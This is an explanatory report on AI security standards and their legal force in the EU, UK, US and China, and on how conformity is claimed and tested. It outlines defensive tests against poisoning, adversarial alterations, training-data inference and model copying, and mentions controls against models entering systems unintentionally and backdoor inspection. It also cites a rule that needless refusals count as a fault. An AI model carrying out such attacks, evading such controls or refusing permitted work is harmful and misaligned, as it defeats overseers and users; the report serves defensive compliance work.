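EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the requested standards to appear. It sets out how a provider should organise its work so that its AI systems meet the Act, for example by assigning responsibilities, controlling changes, managing suppliers and reporting serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft gives a system that a company develops and uses internally as an example of one "put into service", so the standard is relevant to the bank as well as to software companies. A catalogue entry records that an approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, which suggests that CEN and CENELEC did not use the shortcut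 here.

The publication date is less clear. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg standards site, already listed EN 18286 as published in July 2026, while the European Parliament gives October. The difference has no legal effect, because the presumption depends on the date of citation.

There is no sign that the Commission has cited EN 18286 or any other standard for the AI Act. The Commission starts reviewing a standard only after it is published. Citing EN 18286 would not create a presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements, because the standard covers quality management.

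Catalogues can mislead readers about whether a standard is harmonised or has been cited in the Official Journal. In June, the entry for CEN-CENELEC's EN 18286 was marked "Not Harmonized", presumably meaning that the standard had not been cited. Legally, EN 18286 became harmonised on adoption, even without a citation, because the Commission had requested it. The same entry gave a publication date of 4 August 2026 alongside the status "Not Published", so at least some of its dates were plans. Some catalogues also generate a dated stage for citation in the Official Journal as part of the normal sequence for such projects, so that date is not evidence of a citation. A provider should look for the Commission's decision in the Official Journal, where such decisions now appear in the L series, the part reserved for legislation.

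### The new dates

The missing standards are one reason why the EU postponed the rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in 2026 and set these dates for high-risk systems:

| Systems | Original date | New date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Assessing loan applications, ranking job applicants |
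| AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | A diagnostic system that is a medical device |

In November 2025, the Commission had instead proposed that the high-risk rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other aids were available, with the two dates now in the law as the latest possible start dates. This would have guaranteed providers some time with the finished standards. But they would have had to plan for an unknown date, and delays in the standards committees would have postponed these rules for everyone.

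Article 15(5) will apply to the bank from 2 December 2027 whether or not the Commission has cited a cybersecurity standard by then. If CEN and CENELEC publish one in early 2027 and the Commission needs six months to review it, the bank will have only a few months with the cited text. It would be sensible to start from the draft now and keep a list of the clauses most likely to change.

The regulation also made other changes, such as adding prohibited practices to the Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026. But it kept the basic rule on standards. The European Parliament's briefing, which postdates the amendment, still describes a presumption of conformity that depends on publication in the Official Journal.

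### Other ways to show compliance

The law provides three other ways to get a similar legal effect for the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have a code of practice with a weaker legal effect.

| Route | Legal basis | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications | AI Act, Article 41 | Presumption of conformity | The Commission can adopt them only if standards fail to arrive or are inadequate |
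| Cybersecurity certificate | AI Act, Article 42 | Presumption for whatever the certificate covers | Existing certificates may not deal with attacks specific to AI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Article 12 of that Act | The system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 | Many high-risk systems fall outside that Act |
| Code of practice | AI Act, Articles 53, 55 and 56 | Helps to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Covers general-purpose models, not high-risk systems |

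Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. It can adopt them only if a request to the standards bodies has run into a problem, such as a missed deadline, and it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. The missed deadlines clearly satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to meet for cybersecurity, because prEN 18282 has already been through its enquiry. If national bodies rejected the draft, the Commission would have a much stronger case.

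Providers might not welcome common specifications. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that departs from common specifications has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission would also have to find the technical knowledge that JTC 21 gets from its members.

A certificate helps show compliance only with the Article 15 requirements it covers, and it must come from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The first such scheme, EUCC, certifies IT products such as smart cards and secure chips. If a bank ran its loan model on a certified chip, the certificate might help to show that outsiders could not read the chip's memory, but it would not help to show that the model was protected against poisoned loan records. A scheme for AI systems would have to include tests for attacks on the model and its data.

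The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products from smart doorbells to accounting software. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that is also such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act if three conditions hold:

- The product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
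- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Under the last condition, a manufacturer cannot rely on good passwords and timely updates alone. According to a recital to the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. This route suits a provider that must comply with both laws, because it covers conventional and AI-specific security together, whereas prEN 18282 covers only part of the subject. The route does not cover accuracy and robustness.

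A firm that sells recruitment software for its customers to install could use this route. The bank could not, because it built its loan system for its own use and does not put it on the market. Medical devices are also outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the maker of a diagnostic system would need another route. The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply only from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment software start to apply.

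Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are arriving at about the same pace as those for the AI Act. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ETSI began the approval process for 17 of them in August 2026. These standards are voluntary, like other harmonised standards, although the article's summary refers to standards that vendors "will have to meet". The first standard to support the law came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

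General-purpose models, such as the language model that the bank downloaded, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 40's presumption of compliance could also apply to these models, but the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. Instead, it endorsed a code of practice in 2025, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The security part of the code is mostly about keeping unreleased model weights from outsiders and disloyal employees.

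The European Commission calls codes of practice and harmonised standards similar "practical tools", but says that only standards give a presumption of conformity. The difference may be small for a model provider that has signed the code and follows it, since the Commission supervises these providers itself and knows the code well. The code has little value as evidence for the bank, because the model provider's compliance with it doesn't show that the bank's loan system can resist an attack.

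### Private texts with legal effect

A cited standard changes a provider's legal position, but private organisations write it, hold the copyright and charge for copies. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat such standards as a purely private matter.

The first case arose from a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that swells. The building cracked and the company sued the supplier, in a dispute that depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. In 2016 the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so it could interpret the text even though a private body had written it. It also held that the presumption under EU product law did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was fit to sell. A software company could therefore be presumed to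 comply with the AI Act and still lose a case against a customer who had bought a defective system.

In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused on copyright grounds. In March 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in access. Once the Commission cites an AI standard, people should therefore be able to get the text without buying it. Free access to EN 18286 is less certain before any citation, because the judgment relied heavily on the legal effects of citation.

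The current dispute is about how the AI standards are made. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups by publishing the experts' affiliations, having consultants name their clients, and releasing minutes and working documents.

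The European Commission accepted that the James Elliott judgment requires "detailed monitoring" of the process, and pointed to its observers, the standards bodies' six-monthly reports and its review before citation. It said that standardisation is a private activity and that it cannot interfere with technical content if the standard fits the law and followed the proper procedure. When the campaigners had earlier asked for the affiliations and for minutes of one of JTC 21's working groups, officials replied that they did not receive minutes directly and had no documents on affiliations. Officials who attend the meetings may know who works for whom, but it is odd for the Commission to monitor the balance of interests in a committee without a written record of its members' affiliations.

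CEN and CENELEC supplied documents and information for the inquiry through the Commission. They had already defended their process in the CEN-CENELEC statement announcing the emergency measures, which describes participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation and mentions a special task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) partly supports this. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and organisations for consumers, trade unions and small businesses took part. Participation in the meeting does not show who wrote the clauses, which was the main concern of the complaint.

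In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important issues remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She pointed out that *Public.Resource.Org* dealt with finished standards and left open whether the public has a similar right to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She also asked which legal instruments the Commission has to make the standards bodies more open.

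The inquiry ended on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration, according to the case page, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken real steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. For AI, this conclusion has to rest largely on the Commission's preparations, because the Commission has yet to complete such a review. Anjinho's office announced the outcome two days later in European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request is a set of suggestions that the Commission encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission can decline these suggestions, and the inquiry did not examine the standards bodies themselves.

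Publishing drafters' affiliations seems the easiest of the campaigners' demands to justify. It would take almost no money or effort, and readers of prEN 18282 could better judge its allowances for providers if they knew how many of its drafters work for providers. Publishing minutes is harder to justify because committees work by consensus, and an expert may be less willing to concede a point if an employer or competitor can later read who conceded it. Publishing decisions and the reasons for them, without names, would address much of the concern.

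By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation, including the citation of standards in the Official Journal. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. If the Commission lacks the power to require more openness, the new regulation would be the natural place to create it. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year, so the present rules will probably still apply when the Commission decides whether to cite the cybersecurity standard.

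## What force the documents have in the United Kingdom, the United States and China

The presumption of conformity with the AI Act exists only under EU law. In the United Kingdom, the United States and China, a company may still have to follow a voluntary document on AI security once a legislature, customer or regulator adopts it.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind someone

A voluntary standard can gain legal force when a law refers to it. In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code on the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as smart cameras. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required makers of such products to avoid shared default passwords, publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities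 and state how long they will supply security updates. A maker that follows the matching provisions of EN 303 645 counts as complying with these duties, though most of the standard is still voluntary.

A government buyer can make a document binding by requiring it in contracts. NIST's SP 800-171 lists security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information. Most companies don't have to follow it, but the Pentagon writes it into contracts with suppliers that handle such information. Those suppliers must pass the requirement on to their subcontractors, so it can reach a small machine shop that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

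A contract can make a standard binding. A shop that takes card payments normally has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which is maintained by a council that the card companies founded. The shop's contract with the bank that processes its payments requires this. A bank that buys loan records to train a model could likewise write EN 304 223 into its contract with the data supplier.

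**A court treats a standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires.** In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel (London)*, an English case reported in 1992, a guest fell over a balcony balustrade that was lower than a British Standard recommended. The Court of Appeal held that such standards did not bind the hotel but were strong evidence of what reasonable care required. Someone harmed by a company's poisoned AI system could similarly point out that EN 304 223 requires security tests and that the company ran none.

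A court can judge a company against a standard it never agreed to follow, but only after somebody has suffered harm. The difference between "shall" and "should" also matters less in court. For example, a judge could ask why a company ignored ETSI's advice to use independent testers.

### The United Kingdom: a voluntary code

A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The UK government took the text to ETSI because it wanted countries to agree on the same baseline requirements for AI models and systems. The trade association techUK also mentions the importance of "internationally agreed and aligned security requirements" in its *Government responses to call for views*.

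Much of the AI that British organisations use comes from foreign companies. A purely British code would have been one more national list for those companies to check, and many would probably have ignored it. ISO and IEC have a wider membership, but ETSI was faster and had already turned the British code for consumer products into a standard.

The UK government gave up some control over the text by taking it to ETSI, but this has had little effect so far because ETSI hardly changed the provisions.

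### BSI after Brexit

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is still a full member of CEN and CENELEC, which changed their membership rules so that it could stay after Brexit. British companies can therefore comment through BSI on drafts such as prEN 18282. Like the other members, BSI must also publish the finished standards nationally.

If CEN and CENELEC adopt prEN 18282 and BSI publishes it as BS EN 18282, it will be a British Standard written to support the EU AI Act, which does not apply in England. A recruitment firm in Leeds that sells its software only in England could choose whether to follow the standard. If the firm also sold the software in France, it would have to comply with the AI Act there, and the British edition would contain the same requirements as the French one.

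British product law has its own version of the presumption of conformity. It depends on "designated standards", which a minister selects for a particular law. The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act, so there is no AI law for which a minister could designate BS EN 18282.

### Whether Britain will make AI security compulsory

The AI text is now a European Standard. The code for consumer products became one in 2020, and Parliament passed a law based on it in 2022, but there does not appear to be a similar law for AI security yet.

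Such a law would be harder to write than the one on consumer products, whose duties are easy to check. An official can switch on a camera and see whether it has a shared password. EN 304 223's requirement to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities would be about as easy to check, but its requirement to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks would be harder, because a law would have to specify which attacks and how much resistance is enough. A British law on AI security might therefore begin with a few of ETSI's 72 provisions and leave the rest voluntary, as the law on consumer products did.

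General laws already cover part of the subject. Data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, including personal data in training sets. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would extend duties to manage cyber risks and report incidents to larger data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Some of those companies run AI systems for their customers. The Bill covers them because of the service they sell, so a firm that builds a model and licenses it to others could fall outside its scope.

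### The United States: voluntary for companies, compulsory for agencies

NIST cannot order a company to follow its documents. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, however, requires federal agencies to protect their information systems and to follow compulsory federal standards. One of these, FIPS 200, requires agencies to select controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls. The duty also covers systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. Systems used for national security have separate rules.

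This does not make everything that NIST publishes compulsory for agencies. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, for example, only supplies names. Three other documents matter more for AI security:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft from December 2025 | Voluntary |
| SP 800-53 control overlays for AI | Concept paper and an outline for one use case | None yet, though agencies already have to use SP 800-53 |
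| SP 800-218A, on secure development of AI models | Final since July 2024 | Voluntary |

The Cyber AI Profile is late, and NIST still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. NIST had planned a fuller draft for 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the profile "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). She also said speed was a priority for the administration.

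An overlay adapts the general catalogue to one kind of system. SP 800-53 already has controls for protecting stored information, for instance, and an overlay could explain how to apply them to model weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, lists five planned use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
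- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST has circulated an outline only for predictive AI. It did so in January 2026 and asked for initial comments by 13 February. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", but the project's page lists no newer draft. An agency that wants to secure a chatbot today must therefore work out for itself how the general controls apply.

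NIST (2026) plans to publish the finished overlays as interagency reports, which usually give information or guidance, so the overlays would not automatically have the same force as SP 800-53. An agency could adopt an overlay when it selects its controls, or the White House budget office could instruct all agencies to do so.

### A document that lost its backing

SP 800-218A is finished, but the executive order behind it is no longer in force. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues add practices specific to AI models to SP 800-218, NIST's general framework for secure software development. On an archived project page, *Secure Software Development Framework* (2025), NIST describes the addition as support for Executive Order 14110. President Biden issued that order, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe,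 Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The revocation did not withdraw SP 800-218A, and NIST still listed it as final in March 2026. Companies can still use it, but they can no longer expect the revoked order to lead to new demands from federal buyers.

From 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed certain secure development practices based on SP 800-218, the general framework. In January 2026 the office withdrew that instruction and let each agency decide what to ask for. A supplier may now need the statement for one agency but not another, although the practices themselves have not changed.

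SP 800-218A could regain some influence through the overlays, which NIST intends to base partly on it. Another possible route is the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, in which Congress directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it to contractors. If the Pentagon uses NIST's guidance for this, defence suppliers might have to follow practices that remain optional for everyone else.

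### The White House accord

The most prominent American commitments of 2026 do not come from NIST. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

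1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to prevent models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
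4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines given in the White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

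"Minimum internal standards" seems to mean rules that each company adopts for itself. These are not standards in the sense of EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090, and they could differ between companies. One company could require a human to approve every internet connection during a test, while another relies on an automatic filter. Neither Mascellino's account nor the list of deadlines mentions an existing standard that the companies have to use. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and these meetings could eventually produce a common text.

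The accord also leaves the requirements for auditors open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help to design a company's controls and then audit its own work, or agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who cut corners.

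Desai's firm sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is still sound, because an outsider cannot compare two favourable reports without knowing what each auditor tested. A deadline for hiring an auditor does little to solve this, particularly since, as Stan notes, the companies have no deadline for finishing the audits.

Naming an existing standard would have helped with part of the problem. An auditor could use EN 304 223 to check whether a company limits its systems' permissions and separates its development environment from other systems. Both measures bear on the accord's aim of keeping models out of other people's systems. The auditor would need something else to assess biological risks or a model's alignment, which are largely outside ETSI's scope.

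Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord's text allows the measures to be turned into law later. Until then, the public promises may have some legal effect through consumer protection law, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. The FTC would have a clear case against a company that told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, but a much harder one if the auditor had merely done a superficial job.

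### China: mandatory and recommended standards

Chinese national standards with the prefix GB (from *guobiao*, "national standard") are mandatory, and those with the prefix GB/T (T for *tuijian*, "recommended") are recommended. Under China's Standardization Law, mandatory standards are for matters such as health, safety and national security, and companies may not sell products or services that fail to meet them. The state only encourages companies to use recommended standards, but if a company publicly declares that it follows one, its products and services must match the declaration.

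AI companies have to deal with both kinds. GB 45438-2025, which sets out how to label AI-generated content, is mandatory. The three standards on generative AI security that took effect on 1 November 2025 are recommended:

- GB/T 45654 covers generative AI services offered to the public.
- GB/T 45652 covers the data used to train and fine-tune models. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard* mentions requirements for timely alerts and a response when a company detects a risk.
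- GB/T 45674 covers data annotation, which is the labelling of data for training.

All three come from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity. GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists the organisations that drafted it, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. As in Europe, companies that would have to satisfy the standard helped to write it, but the Chinese standard identifies them.

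Much of GB/T 45654 is about the content of a model's outputs, although its title includes the word "cybersecurity". The term *anquan* here covers both safety and security. The standard lists 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all of them. A provider also may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

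The parts about attacks are shorter and have fewer numbers. Providers have to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, audit the software components they use, and monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. They also have to keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. Most of these requirements are similar to those in the European standard EN 304 223.

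### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" makes less difference in practice when a company needs something from the regulator. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a 2023 Chinese regulation, apply to services for the public. If such a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260's documents give the pass marks for the assessment, which are not in the regulation itself.

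This arrangement predates the national standard. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Although it ranks below a GB/T standard, the document described its contents as requirements that providers "must follow". Providers making a filing were to assess themselves against its ninth chapter and submit the report. TC260 also intended the authorities to refer to it when judging a service. GB/T 45654 grew out of that document, and its introduction states that the standard supports filing and registration, testing and evaluation.

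No Chinese law requires a company launching a public chatbot to follow GB/T 45654 as such. But the official who handles the company's filing needs some way to judge its assessment, and the standard contains a checklist. If the chatbot scores 86%, the company could argue that the 90% threshold is only recommended, but it needs approval from the official's office before launch, so it will probably retrain the model instead.

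The same pressure can apply to advice inside the standard. The annex on assessment methods is "for reference", which corresponds to "informative" in a European text. It describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and calls for weekly updates to the keywords and monthly updates to the questions. A company with 8,000 keywords may still conform to the main requirements, but an official who checks its filing against the annex line by line might send it back.

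The standard's force is less certain after a service launches. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre that translated GB/T 45654, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. The doubt seems most justified for continuing duties. An official can examine a test report before approving a service, but would have to check repeatedly whether the company still updates its keywords every week. The standard calls for a new internal assessment after important model updates, so the company judges its own work.

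### One statement in three places

Suppose a British company sells an assistant that answers people's questions about housing benefits. Its brochure says: "We conform to EN 304 223."

In a UK tender, a supplier's statement of conformity matters if the buyer has asked for it. A city council could require BS EN 304 223 in its specification, but under the Procurement Act 2023 a buyer that refers to a British standard must also accept an equivalent one from elsewhere. A competitor from Singapore could therefore offer a different standard and try to show that it is equivalent. If the council writes the standard into the contract, the supplier must keep conforming to it, and failing to do so can be a breach.

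The council should also ask which role the supplier means. If the council runs the assistant itself, it is the System Operator, and the supplier's conformity as a Developer does not cover the council's duties. The supplier may separately need a certificate under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic IT security that many public contracts require.

In a US federal purchase, conformity with EN 304 223 does not replace the federal security controls. A housing agency, for example, has to apply the SP 800-53 controls to the system and authorise it before use. A cloud service normally also goes through FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud security. Federal policy encourages agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, so the agency could require EN 304 223 in the contract in addition to the federal controls.

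The supplier can still reuse the records behind its statement of conformity, although it will have to reorganise them and fill many gaps. ETSI requires an asset inventory, access controls, logs and a tested incident plan, all of which have counterparts in SP 800-53. If the contract requires EN 304 223 and the supplier knowingly makes a false claim of conformity to get paid, it may face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

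**In a Chinese service filing**, the statement carries little weight. Suppose the company adapts the assistant to answer questions about Chinese housing policy and wants to offer it to the public in China. Its records on the origin of public training data would help with the standard's rules on data sources, and its separate development environment would be a good start on the rule about training and inference. But EN 304 223 has no list of forbidden content and no pass mark for answers. The company would have to build a bank of test questions covering all 31 risks, including political ones that its British engineers may never have considered. It would also need questions that the assistant should *not* refuse, because unnecessary refusals count as a fault under GB/T 45654. An assistant that avoided every question about Chinese history or ethnic groups could therefore fail even if it resisted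 attacks well.

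## How conformity is claimed and checked

A supplier can state in a brochure that it conforms to EN 304 223 without anyone else having examined its AI system. The value of such a claim depends on what the document requires and who has checked that the system meets those requirements.

### What a company can truthfully claim

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays, and a hospital wants to know how well the software resists attack. The company could truthfully make different claims under different documents.

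| Document | A claim that could be true | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | "As a Developer, we meet every requirement that applies to us" | How strong the measures are |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | "We used it to look for threats and choose measures" | Which measures the company chose |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | "An outside body has certified our management of information security" | Whether the model resists attack |
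| ISO/IEC 42001 | "An outside body has certified our management of AI" | Whether the model resists attack |
| prEN 18282 | "We used the May 2026 draft as a guide" | Whether the final text will be the same |

An assessor can check the "shall" provisions of EN 304 223 one by one, but ETSI provides no form for recording the results. Its standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, includes a form on which a manufacturer notes whether each provision applies and whether the product meets it. The fracture company would benefit from drawing up a similar list, since a bare statement of conformity is of little use to a hospital.

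The ISO abstract reproduced in *ISO/IEC 27090* describes the standard as guidance, so it contains no requirements for an auditor to certify against. Certifiers may still issue certificates for it, because they already do so for ISO/IEC 27017, a guidance document on cloud security, usually alongside an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. A hospital that receives an "ISO/IEC 27090 certificate" should ask which requirements the certifier used.

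ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage security or AI. The auditor checks, for example, that the company assesses its risks, assigns someone to treat them and reviews the results. Certification doesn't require anyone to test the model by attacking it, so a company could hold both certificates and still sell software that misses a fracture whenever someone changes a few pixels in the image.

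The certificates are still useful, because a company with working routines is more likely to notice such a weakness and fix it. But the hospital should read the scope on each certificate, because it may cover only a single office or department. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, where the company lists the controls it uses and explains why it has left others out.

### ETSI's guide and its assessment method

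ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128, takes the provisions in order. For each, it describes the threat and gives example measures for four kinds of organisation:

- one that builds a chatbot on another company's language model
- a software company that trains a fraud detection model
- a company that sells access to its own large language model
- a small organisation that develops an open-access language model

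The guide's examples vary with the size of the organisation. A large organisation would put its risk assessments through a formal governance framework, while a small one describes on a wiki page how it does them. Organisations can also meet the provisions in ways the guide doesn't mention.

The guide makes some vague words more precise. For example, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously for high risks to once a year for lower ones, so a company that reviews its security training every three years would not meet that definition. The definition applies only to the guide, which cannot set requirements, but an assessor could reasonably cite it.

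ETSI intends the guide to help with test plans but leaves the verification of conformity to a companion specification, TS 104 216. That specification was unfinished when ETSI adopted the standard that refers assessors to it. TS 104 216 was not on Cadzow's list of the committee's active work in May 2025, a month after the requirements first came out as a technical specification. It was still in development in January 2026, according to an announcement on Wired-Gov, and there is no clear sign that ETSI has published it since.

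ETSI's earlier specification for assessing consumer devices, TS 103 701, suggests how conformity with the AI provisions could be checked. It sets out test cases for each provision of EN 303 645. In some, the assessor compares the manufacturer's description of the product with the provision, and in others the assessor tests the product. To check for shared default passwords, an assessor would read how the manufacturer generates passwords and then examine real devices. The same approach would work for many of the AI provisions, although resistance to attack is a matter of degree, unlike whether a password is shared.

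### What prEN 18282 adds on testing

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for high-risk systems, prEN 18282, has a clause of about three pages on verification and testing. Applied to the fracture software, the main kinds of test might work like this:

- **Poisoning resistance.** Testers add wrongly labelled X-rays to a copy of the training data and see whether the company's checks catch them.
- **Adversarial testing.** Testers choose the relevant attacks, then alter X-rays until the software misses a fracture.
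- **Confidentiality.** Testers try to work out from the software's answers whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data.
- **Exploitation of the model or algorithm.** Testers look for flaws in the model itself, such as a type of image that always produces the same answer.
- **Composite and red-team testing.** Testers combine attacks as a real opponent would. They might copy the model by sending it many queries, use the copy to find alterations that work, and then try these on the original.

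A separate subclause covers what adversarial testing assumes about the attacker's knowledge, which can change the result completely. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which pixels to change, whereas one who can only submit X-rays has to search by trial and error. A low success rate for the second attacker is little evidence that the first would also fail.

Another subclause covers "life cycle triggers", which are presumably events, such as retraining, that make new tests necessary. ETSI recommends new tests after a major update but does not require them. The draft's documentation clause covers the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use. An assessor could use these records to trace a threat through to a test result.

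The last testing subclause covers acceptance criteria, the results a system needs in order to pass. It is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain figures for every kind of high-risk system. Providers will probably have to set and justify their own criteria. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" in the scope clause for judging whether a measure is adequate, but these need not be numbers that apply to everyone.

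### Publishing hashes: provision 5.2.4-1.2

This provision requires Developers to publish a hash, or file fingerprint, for each part of a model that they supply to others. For the fracture company, an assessor could check this in three steps:

1. List every model component that the company supplies, such as the weights and configuration files.
2. Find the hash that the company has released for each one.
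3. Download each file as a customer would, compute its hash and compare the two.

The company fails if a hash is missing or doesn't match. The check might take an afternoon, and two assessors should reach the same answer.

A few details still call for judgement. ETSI doesn't require a particular hash algorithm, so a company could use MD5, an old algorithm for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. ETSI's guide gives SHA-256, a much stronger algorithm, as an example. The place of publication also matters, because if the hash is only on the server that holds the file, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. The guide suggests that the developer of an open-access model publish the hash in several places, including its own website and the model hub. An assessor could recommend this to the fracture company but couldn't fail it for using one server.

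If the company keeps the model on its own servers and hospitals send in their X-rays, the company supplies no components, so the assessor should record "not applicable" instead of a pass. The guide treats an organisation that builds a chatbot on someone else's model the same way.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the company hashed. If somebody poisoned the model during training, the hash will still match.

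### Withstanding attacks: provision 5.1.2-2

Here both Developers and System Operators must design and implement a system to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", failures and unexpected inputs. The assessor can begin with the design. ETSI's guide recommends threat modelling, followed by a documented control for each risk and specific test cases to check whether it works. If the company never considered altered X-rays, or considered them and did nothing, the assessor has good grounds to fail it.

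A company that did the testing but got a mixed result is harder to assess. Suppose its testers altered 1,000 X-rays that the software had read correctly, and the software then missed fractures in 30 of them. The standard does not specify whether a 3% failure rate counts as withstanding the attack. One assessor might pass the software because most attacks failed, while another might fail it because an attacker needs only one alteration that works.

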